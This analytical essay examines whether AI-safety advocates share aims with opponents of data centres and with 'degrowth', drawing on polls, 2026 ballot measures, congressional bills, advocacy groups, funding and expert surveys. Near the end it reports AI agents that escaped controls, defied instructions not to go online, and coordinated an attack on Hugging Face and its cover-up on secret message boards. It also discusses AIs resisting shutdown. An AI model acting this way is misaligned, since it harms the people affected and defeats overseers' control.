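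Lind isn't an accelerationist. He considers worries about water and electricity prices legitimate, and thinks people who oppose all AI regulation are as misguided as technophobes. His claim is about people who campaign against data centres. It could be true of them and still not apply to people who fear extinction from AI, unless the two groups share members, money or campaigns.

### What opponents of data centres object to

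Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of Americans surveyed in March 2026 would oppose an AI data centre near them. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned effects on resources, including 18 per cent who mentioned water and 18 per cent energy. Lind quotes these results and adds that 12 per cent of opponents worried about jobs and only 4 per cent about AI itself.

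Fear of AI explains little of the local opposition to data centres. Gallup asked about building one nearby, though, and one more data centre hardly changes the risk of extinction, so the poll doesn't show that few people fear AI.

Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data centre. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) concludes that data centres have become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. But most Americans don't live near one, whatever they think of them, so it would be more useful to compare the shares of opponents and supporters who do. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, however, people who used AI regularly were much less negative than others about AI, but not about data centres, so many Americans seem to judge the two separately.

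Lind accepts that most opponents have practical concerns, but he suspects many Democrats of following a party line. Companies build most data centres in areas that lean Republican, yet Gallup found that 56 per cent of Democrats were strongly opposed, against 39 per cent of Republicans. Women were also more likely than men to be strongly opposed. Lind infers that a Democratic woman in a big city is only pretending to care about rural families. Other results in the survey make this doubtful. Total opposition did not differ meaningfully between cities and the countryside, and most supporters of both parties were opposed. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the professor who runs a statewide poll in Ohio found urban, suburban and rural voters equally worried about electricity bills.

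A better test of Lind's theory is whether the people who oppose data centres also oppose other large projects. In Gallup's March survey, 71 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their area, and 53 per cent said they would oppose a nuclear power plant. At least a quarter of data-centre opponents therefore didn't oppose a nuclear plant, which would be an odd position for somebody hostile to industry. People who worry about the environment are more likely to oppose data centres, at 78 per cent, but 52 per cent of people who don't worry about it also oppose them.

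### From a letter to Congress to the ballot

Lind's description fits the campaign's national organisers better than it fits the public. On 8 December 2025 more than 230 organisations asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centres. The signatories of Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) include Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Frack Action and several groups that oppose nuclear power, such as the Coalition for a Nuclear Free Great Lakes. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) reports that Jane Kleeb, who helped lead Nebraska's fight against Keystone XL, now campaigns against AI infrastructure too.

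These are many of the people Lind has in mind, but that doesn't mean they oppose growth. Someone can oppose a pipeline because they want the same energy to come from wind and sunlight. The signatories complained that fossil fuels supply 56 per cent of data centres' electricity, and they wanted the halt to last only until Congress had passed adequate regulations. They also blamed data centres for most of a 21.3 per cent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. That claim is doubtful, because fuel prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They mentioned lost jobs and social instability but not the danger of losing control of AI. No AI safety group signed, nor did any organisation with "degrowth" in its name.

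Many local campaigners come from the environmental justice movement, which asks who benefits from industry and who has to live with its pollution. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the current opposition back to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre. In Joliet, Illinois, Black and Latino residents had spent years fighting pollution from warehouses and trucks before nearly 80 per cent of voters chose to restrict data centres. This supports Lind's view that the coalition is older than the issue. But these residents wanted cleaner air and a say in what companies build near them, both of which are possible in a growing economy.

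The AI safety argument entered the campaign in March 2026 with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill. Lind points out that Sanders's press release listed four dangers and put the loss of control over AI last, which he finds strange for a threat to humanity's survival. The bill has almost the opposite emphasis. The findings in Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* begin with warnings about AI from company heads and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe people out. They also quote the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The only finding about electricity concerns a single data centre in Louisiana.

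The bill's conditions combine the two sets of worries. Congress would have to protect workers and electricity customers, and require federal approval of AI products before their release. New data centres could not worsen climate change, and local communities could refuse them. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, which would not protect a town's water supply but would address the worry that AI is dangerous wherever companies build it.

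A critic could reasonably doubt that this moratorium would ever end, because almost any large data centre adds to greenhouse gas emissions while power grids still burn gas and coal, and Congress would have to agree on laws about jobs and wealth as well as safety. The sponsors also may not have shared the fear of extinction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Ocasio-Cortez on the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples were the immigration police using AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

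Food & Water Watch said that its movement had "driven" Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to act. Its *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the group and its allies launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition in June 2026, and that more than 500 organisations had joined. Some of the best-known American environmental groups stayed out. Transcend Media Service's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* notes that the Sierra Club did not sign a letter that more than 500 groups sent to Congress that month.

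Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, but the state's Democratic governor vetoed it. In June, 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause of up to one year on data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, also citing water and noise. A technology industry group said a year was far too long, and the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs", according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul used "progress" to mean better lives, while the industry and the union were worried about growth and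 jobs, and none of them was arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

### The conservatives who joined

Lind's coalition consists entirely of people on the left and lovers of small places, but conservatives organised what seems to have been the first nationwide protest against data centres. Humans First, which campaigns for an "America First AI policy", planned rallies for 18 July. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the 2009 conservative movement against government spending, and compared the two revolts in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Techstrong IT counted more than 140 demonstrations in some 40 states. The protesters raised the same concerns as Greenpeace, mainly water, electricity and secretive permits.

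At one protest against a data centre used by the company CoreWeave, a few progressives worried that Humans First also stood for things they strongly opposed, such as the immigration police and attacks on women's rights. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how the local organiser, who says she belongs to neither side, kept trying to bring the conversation back to the data centre. A left-wing writer for Spitfire News found the Humans First website full of traditional conservative rhetoric, but pointed out that some protesters didn't agree with it or even know about it.

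Spotlight PA (2026) reports that more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting about 1,500 planned data centres, and describes these as distinct fights that only look like one movement from a distance. That description seems better than Lind's, although the fights increasingly share organisers and advice.

### What voters decided in November

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Trackers' totals differ slightly, but the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the local government approves large industrial projects.

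Some measures banned data centres outright. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters of voters chose to keep them out, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many other measures were much narrower, applying only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts or only for a limited period such as 180 days. A town that accepts a 20-megawatt data centre but refuses a 200-megawatt one is regulating the industry rather than rejecting it.

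Lind calls the campaign "more 'astroturf' than grass-roots", meaning that organisations created the appearance of popular anger. The November results are hard to reconcile with that. Mother Jones reports that 77 per cent of voters across all the measures favoured restrictions, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of them. One group on the opponents' side estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, money doesn't explain why the campaigns won. National groups may have taught residents how to write a petition, but they could hardly have made three-quarters of voters in an Ohio town support it.

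Angela Huffman, the president of Farm Action, was one of the organisers in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where nearly 77 per cent voted for a ban. She said she doesn't oppose AI or development in general but thinks the industry has ignored local people, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Campaigners have a reason to present themselves as moderate, but her complaints about tax breaks and the loss of farmland are specific, and a developer could answer them.

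### A separate bill about superintelligence

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its official summary includes no conditions about water, electricity or the climate, unlike the moratorium bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified the act by citing incidents in which AI systems developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers.

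Its supporters were also different, and included several employees of leading AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Someone who thinks it could go extremely right is worried about the risk and doesn't seem to dislike technology. A week earlier, Sanders had held a briefing with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to Common Dreams.

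The bill may reach further than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. AI safety advocates usually mean something far beyond human ability. A strict regulator might apply the bill's definition to models that companies already sell, so an accelerationist who fears that a narrow ban would grow has a reasonable complaint about the drafting. The penalties are also severe, including a "corporate death penalty" that would force a company that broke the ban to dissolve.

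Sanders is therefore the most important link between the campaign against data centres and the campaign against superintelligence, but he is a poor example of a degrowther. In June he introduced a bill to create a public investment fund from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which suggests that he does not want to shut the industry down.

### The groups that campaign on extinction

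The main groups that campaign on extinction risk began separately from the environmental coalition, and most of them began earlier. The table compares them with the two largest networks opposing data centres.

| Group | Who started or leads it | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, in 2014 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
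| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, in 2023 | An international pause on the most powerful AI |
| Stop AI | The activists Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, in 2024 | A permanent ban on AI that could replace or surpass people |
| Stop Data Centers Coalition | Food & Water Watch and its allies, in 2026 | A national halt to new data centres |
| Humans First | Chaired by the conservative activist Amy Kremer | An "America First" AI policy and a public voice on data centres |

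The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. Tegmark told AFP that AI has "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish" (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). PauseAI says on its website that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which makes it the hardest of the three to reconcile with a wish for AI to arrive later. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, a tactic familiar from climate protests. But protesters can copy a tactic without adopting the cause behind it, and Stop AI's demand still concerns one kind of technology.

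FLI organised both of the statements that Sanders quoted in his moratorium bill. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 has an unusually varied list of signatories. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland and a longtime campaigner for climate justice, also signed. Some people, such as Robinson and Bill McKibben, therefore support both causes. But Branson, who founded an airline and a space-tourism company, is an unlikely supporter of degrowth.

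In March 2026 FLI published a longer Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its five themes are human control, concentrated power, the protection of human experience, liberty, and companies' responsibility for harm. None of them concerns the environment or the size of the economy. PauseAI and Humans First signed it, along with teachers, actors, evangelical Christians and part of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions.

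The lists of signatories give a rough measure of how much the movements overlap. Progressive Democrats of America appears to be the only national organisation that signed both the December letter on data centres and the declaration, whose signatories are listed below the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, which helps to run the Stop Data Centers Coalition, also signed the declaration, as did the Arizona Green Party. Only a handful of names are shared among hundreds of organisations. The lists can miss informal cooperation, but if the two movements were one, it would be surprising for Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch all to be absent from the declaration.

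Unions show how different the alliances are. Part of the AFL-CIO backed the declaration on AI, but the federation's plumbers and pipefitters opposed New York's pause because they build data centres. A union can want both protection from automation and the construction work.

### Who pays

The largest funder of AI safety also funds work to increase economic growth. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI safety, and in early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research alone. In March 2025 it launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, which plans to spend $120 million over three years to speed up scientific progress and remove obstacles to building homes and infrastructure.

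This funding is better evidence than a list of opinions, because the money could have gone to something else. In the mid-2010s, Open Philanthropy began funding groups that want more housing. That was years before anybody called AI safety advocates "decels", so it can't have been trying to answer the insult. It has also supported the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work.

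The fund is limited evidence, because a large foundation has separate teams that may disagree with each other, and a researcher who receives an AI safety grant may not share the donor's views on housing. A critic who thinks that slowing AI would reduce growth by far more than new homes could add won't care what else the donor supports. But someone who claims that degrowth money pays for AI safety would have to explain why the field's main donor spends about $40 million a year on growth.

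FLI's funding has a similar history. Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, two years before he set out d/acc. But in the 2026 midterms Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI, according to Mother Jones. That year, FLI's advertising campaign for AI regulation, "Protect What's Human", had a budget of up to $8 million.

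Opponents of both movements have published much larger or more sinister figures. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claims that effective altruists spent $5.9 billion over six years, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* repeats the figure. The total includes lobbying, left-leaning political causes and general charitable grants. Because effective altruists also fund work unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets, it shows very little about AI spending. By contrast, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* thanked PauseAI for admitting that it had money only until October. This suggests that very little of any money available to stop AI was reaching the people who hold the protests.

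The American Energy Institute makes a similar accusation, that groups opposing data centres received more than $39 million from foreign left-wing billionaires, according to The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure*. Many of these groups worked on pipelines, rivers or nuclear waste long before the AI boom, so a donor may have given the money for other work, as with the Bezos grant that Yglesias discusses. The earlier accusation was against effective altruists rather than foreign left-wing donors, which one wouldn't expect if a single network paid for everything.

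The Washington Examiner also traces the origins of Humans First to effective altruists. If that is right, people from AI safety helped start an organisation that held more than 140 protests against data centres. This would be the closest thing to a joint campaign, but it would connect AI safety with Trump voters rather than with degrowth.

### Allies with different reasons

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers could both support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted less competition. Most cooperation between AI safety advocates and other opponents of AI is similar, in that the groups support the same policy for different reasons and agree about almost nothing else. The safety advocates' partners usually have more respectable motives than the bootleggers did.

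FLI advertises how little its allies otherwise agree on, which suggests that they don't share a worldview. Its head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue puts Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck on the same side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who works on AI safety, has likewise formed an alliance with Kremer's conservatives, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

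One way to tell whether opponents of AI development share beliefs or are only allied for convenience is to ask what would satisfy each group. After the November votes, an industry group promised that its data centres would not put more strain on local power and water. The National Law Review advises developers to pay for their own infrastructure or generate electricity on site. If companies did all this, many neighbours might drop their objections, but people who fear superintelligence would gain nothing and might be worse off if construction then went faster. Likewise, Amodei's waiting periods for new models wouldn't lower electricity bills.

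Nuclear power would divide the allies even sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares advocate it, while several groups that signed the December letter exist mainly to oppose it. If a company proposed to run its data centre on a new reactor, the anti-nuclear groups would have a second reason to object, while some AI safety advocates would welcome the reactor but still worry about the data centre.

One objection is that motives matter less once people work together. Sanders's moratorium bill already combines concerns about extinction and electricity prices, and the steady-state economists' "Limits to AI Act" tries to address both in a single programme. Campaigners who appear at the same events for years may also come to hold similar opinions. Spotlight PA suggests that the fight over data centres might be in a "pre-partisan phase", before it divides along the usual political lines as climate and energy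 did.

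## Whether opinions on AI divide into two camps

Opinions on AI don't fit well on a single line from wanting progress to fearing it, though words such as "decel" and "accelerationist" imply that they do. If they did, people who expected great benefits from AI would rarely expect a disaster too, and arguments about the danger would mostly be about whether progress is good. The evidence fits neither expectation well.

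### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show that has featured both Verdon and Yudkowsky. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes.

They used language models to break the guests' statements into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each one. DeepSeek and Claude did every task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared both answers with the source and made the final choice. A premise could be a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The models also supplied premises that speakers left unstated. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence forever to writing the most complex program ever without a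 single bug. His argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs.

Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, giving 9,182 pairs. In 82 per cent of them, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. For each of these pairs, the researchers used the models to identify "root" disagreements, meaning ones that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. If people argued equally about every kind of premise, each kind's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

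| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for a small share of the root disagreements. Values account for only about a ninth, less than one would expect from how often they come up. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AIs could help people recover from a failure.

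The pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans, while the optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying question as whether engineers design an AI's behaviour or whether it emerges in ways they can't foresee. Someone who strongly favours economic growth could give either answer.

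Podcast guests aren't a random sample, and presumably few of them want their economies to shrink. The method counts a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing, so it would miss the difference between a speaker who cares a lot about growth and an opponent who never mentions it. It also couldn't detect a hidden motive, which people often allege when they call someone anti-progress.

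Koçak and colleagues reply that an experiment that gave people much more time to reveal their values had a similar result. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about two months of discussion. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, so they had hardly converged. But even the sceptics saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was about how soon AI would become powerful.

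The podcast study also excluded 40 pairs of conclusions about extinction because the same person had made both conclusions in each pair, so at least a few guests had argued on both sides.

### Expecting great good and possible disaster

Surveys suggest that this mixture is common among experts. In the most recent, which Severin Field published in 2025, the answers of 111 AI experts clustered into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Koçak and colleagues found much the same division, which concerns control rather than progress. Across both of Field's groups, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

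Only 21 per cent of the experts Field surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning about them may make people worry, or perhaps only people who are already worried look into them.

Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The same share of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. Since both groups were majorities, some of the experts who expected a positive effect must also have been more worried about too little regulation.

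In the largest survey, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 68 per cent thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. Of these optimists, 48 per cent, or about a third of all the researchers, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

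These numbers are rough. Only about 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the share who gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the wording. Opinions may well have changed since 2023. But only a very large error could account for that whole third, and accelerationists would have trouble classing the people in it as either allies or decels.

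The founders of the leading AI companies have long been both hopeful and fearful about AI. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview by Yascha Mounk, Mallaby says that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. OpenAI's founders then wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's wanted to be safer than OpenAI. Mallaby thinks these founders are an exaggerated version of everybody else, since most people find new technology both exciting and frightening and go ahead anyway.

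One plan for delay drew criticism for expecting too much growth. AI 2040, the sequel to the well-known scenario AI 2027, proposes that the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040. According to *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, the plan also assumes that the economy would grow by 50 per cent in 2032 and by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037, while employment fell to 12 per cent. The newsletter calls these assumptions absurd, and it may be right, but people who want output to double every year are not advocating degrowth.

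Ordinary Americans are much gloomier than the experts. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) cites a Pew poll in which 16 per cent expected AI to be good for society, 40 per cent expected it to be bad, and 31 per cent expected it to be equally good and bad. People can be gloomy about AI without being gloomy about technology in general. In Edelman's 2024 survey of 28 countries, about three-quarters of people trusted technology companies, but only about half trusted companies that develop AI. A gap that large is hard to explain if worry about AI is just a dislike of technology, although trust in companies isn't the same as optimism.

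### More camps, and what sorting does to them

Many people in the field would instead divide opinion into "AI ethics" and "AI safety". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the quarrel between these two camps. It became heated in March 2023, when researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions, criticized the open letter calling for a six-month pause. According to the stereotypes, the ethics camp cares about discrimination and thinks AI is overhyped, while the safety camp cares about extinction and believes the hype.

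Bristow and colleagues accept that AI safety and AI ethics researchers give very different odds of an AI escaping human control and come from different academic disciplines. AI safety research mostly tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to people who are already badly off. But both groups blame competition between companies and a lack of accountability, and they support many of the same rules. Members of each group also disagree with one another on questions such as whether AI will soon do most paid work and whether models that anyone can download are dangerous.

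The journalist Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* divides people into worriers, accelerationists and critics, according to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Worriers and accelerationists both think that human-level AI is possible, which critics doubt. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry. Critics and accelerationists both think that hypothetical threats to humanity shouldn't determine today's policy. The three groups don't fit on a single line, because each pair agrees on something that the third group rejects.

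None of this rules out a single line. Opinions on taxes and abortion have no logical connection, yet someone who knows an American's view of one can often guess the other. Bristow and colleagues call this bundling of separate opinions *ideological sorting*.

When opinions on separate issues line up, fewer people agree with each side on at least one issue. Suppose half of 100 people want AI to slow down, and half oppose nuclear power. If the two opinions are unrelated, about 25 people want slower AI and more reactors, and another 25 want faster AI and no reactors, so about half the group agrees with each side on one issue. If 90 of the 100 come to pair slower AI with no reactors, or faster AI with more reactors, only 10 people still agree with each side on one issue.

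Bristow and colleagues call people like these "surprising validators" because they can make one group understandable to another. An accelerationist is more likely to listen to a warning about AI from someone who campaigns for reactors than from someone who campaigns against them. As sorting increases, such messengers become rare, and people more easily believe that their opponents are all alike. Sorting also weakens a protection for minorities, since a majority on one question is less likely to include members of the minority on another. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts could harden into conflicts over identity and values.

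Warnings about AI found some unexpected supporters in 2026. In The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI*, senior editor Andrew Day agrees with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, whom he usually mocks, that AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Day also describes a developing consensus on the right that "AI doomerism" is foolish or worse, and says that the magazine's own executive director disagrees with him. If that consensus grows, conservatives who worry about AI will be pressured to keep quiet.

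Klein, a columnist who co-wrote *Abundance*, also fits poorly into two camps, because he worries about AI but wants more building. His example shows that the combination is possible, but not how common it is. To find that out, someone would have to ask the same large group of AI safety advocates about AI, nuclear power, housing and growth.

Francis Fukuyama and Nick Bostrom now both warn about AI, though they took opposite sides on whether people should improve themselves with technology. In 2004 Fukuyama, a political scientist best known for arguing that liberal democracy might be the end point of political history, called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas. Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, published a reply defending it. In *Delegation and Destruction*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, Fukuyama writes that learning more about the future of AI has made him better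 appreciate its real dangers.

Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* suggests one reason support for regulation grew in 2026. It argues that, until then, people who wanted rules couldn't clearly define the harm they wanted to prevent. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was very good at breaking into computer systems, gave them a specific one. People can respond to that sort of evidence whatever they think about progress.

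### Do both sides share one ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject this division because they think accelerationists and AI safety advocates belong together. In a 2024 paper they call the shared ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform human beings or spread minds through space, and longtermism holds that shaping the distant future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the ideology to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that accelerationists and AI safety advocates both want human-level AI to bring about a utopia and mostly disagree about how to get there. They prefer systems built for specific tasks, which engineers can test properly.

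The history of the field partly supports Gebru and Torres. Yudkowsky once tried to hasten superintelligence, and Bostrom hopes for a civilisation spread across galaxies. If Gebru and Torres are right, such people are almost the opposite of anti-progress.

But the theory fits others much less well. Many of the unions, evangelical Christians and conservatives who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration have no interest in becoming posthuman. Bristow and colleagues report the objection that the acronym merges distinct ideas. They also report that some researchers think preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its early advocates believed. The second point seems right. If an engineer with repulsive political opinions says that a bridge is about to collapse, somebody should still inspect it.

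People grouped under the supposed ideology also seriously disagree with each other. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Gebru and Torres could cite this as confirmation of what they say about the companies, but it also shows that a prominent AI safety advocate regards that dream as a threat.

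Some technologists seem willing to see machines replace people. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story by Lovely, reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist", meaning unfairly biased towards one's own species. The AI researcher Richard Sutton said that "we should not resist succession". This is a disagreement about values, and better forecasts won't settle it. It also divides people who call themselves friends of progress, such as Page and Vitalik Buterin, who both love technology but disagree sharply about what should survive it.

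### The left's dispute over extinction warnings

Many writers on the left think the warnings are false because AI isn't powerful enough, a reason accelerationists rarely give. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* finds that publications such as The Nation and The New Republic agree that language models merely predict the next word, and argues that this belief has led the left to treat questions about AI's future abilities as settled.

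The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such statements "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, warnings that AI could kill everyone imply that it is very powerful and therefore worth investing in. They also give companies an excuse to hurry, because the companies can say that somebody less careful will build it if they don't.

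Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. This makes his argument more plausible but also less damaging to theirs, since a sincere warning can be good for business and still be true. The sales theory also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell, such as the staff of MIRI, give the same warning, or why Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies.

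Seymour's more important argument is that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. When researchers say a model "wants" something, he argues, they are only describing a regular pattern in its output. He thinks people who fear superintelligence mistake this description for a real cause that could produce new goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

Seymour may be right that language models have no inner life, but an AI without feelings could still resist being switched off if resisting helped it finish a task. A chess program doesn't want anything either, yet it protects its queen without being given a separate goal of keeping the queen safe, because programs that protect their queens tend to win. Whether real AI systems will resist being switched off, and how strongly, depends on how companies train them, so we can't infer the answer from the thermostat comparison.

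The two sides interpret the attack on Hugging Face differently. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's view that the agents didn't rebel, since engineers had connected them to powerful tools and loosened their restrictions to test them. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published a day after Seymour's article, Leigh Phillips replies to the left's sceptics in general and stresses that the agents defied explicit instructions not to go online. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that about 1,200 agents planned the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards they had built.

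These accounts are compatible. The engineers made the attack possible, and the agents did something nobody had asked for. AI safety researchers have long worried about systems that do harm while pursuing a task, and such harm doesn't require a machine to rebel.

Seymour also thinks that hype inflates AI's scientific achievements. His example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. He objects that it built on the work of two mathematicians and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the problem as unsolved. But nearly all mathematics builds on earlier work, and the institute's rules require it to wait at least two years after a solution is published before awarding its prize.

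Phillips admits that predictions of doom have a poor record, but points out that the wolf eventually comes in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He wants trade unions and the state to confront the danger together. Lovely had already complained in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* that the left was not engaging seriously with AI and so was losing its chance to shape it.

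Lovely calls his own position "reformer". He thinks a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and an AI that escapes control both result from competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* argues that nobody should pursue machines able to replace all human labour without strong public support and a scientific consensus that they are safe. An accelerationist would call that anti-progress, but Lovely objects to a few companies making the decision for everybody, and his objection would still apply if the machines made the economy grow enormously.

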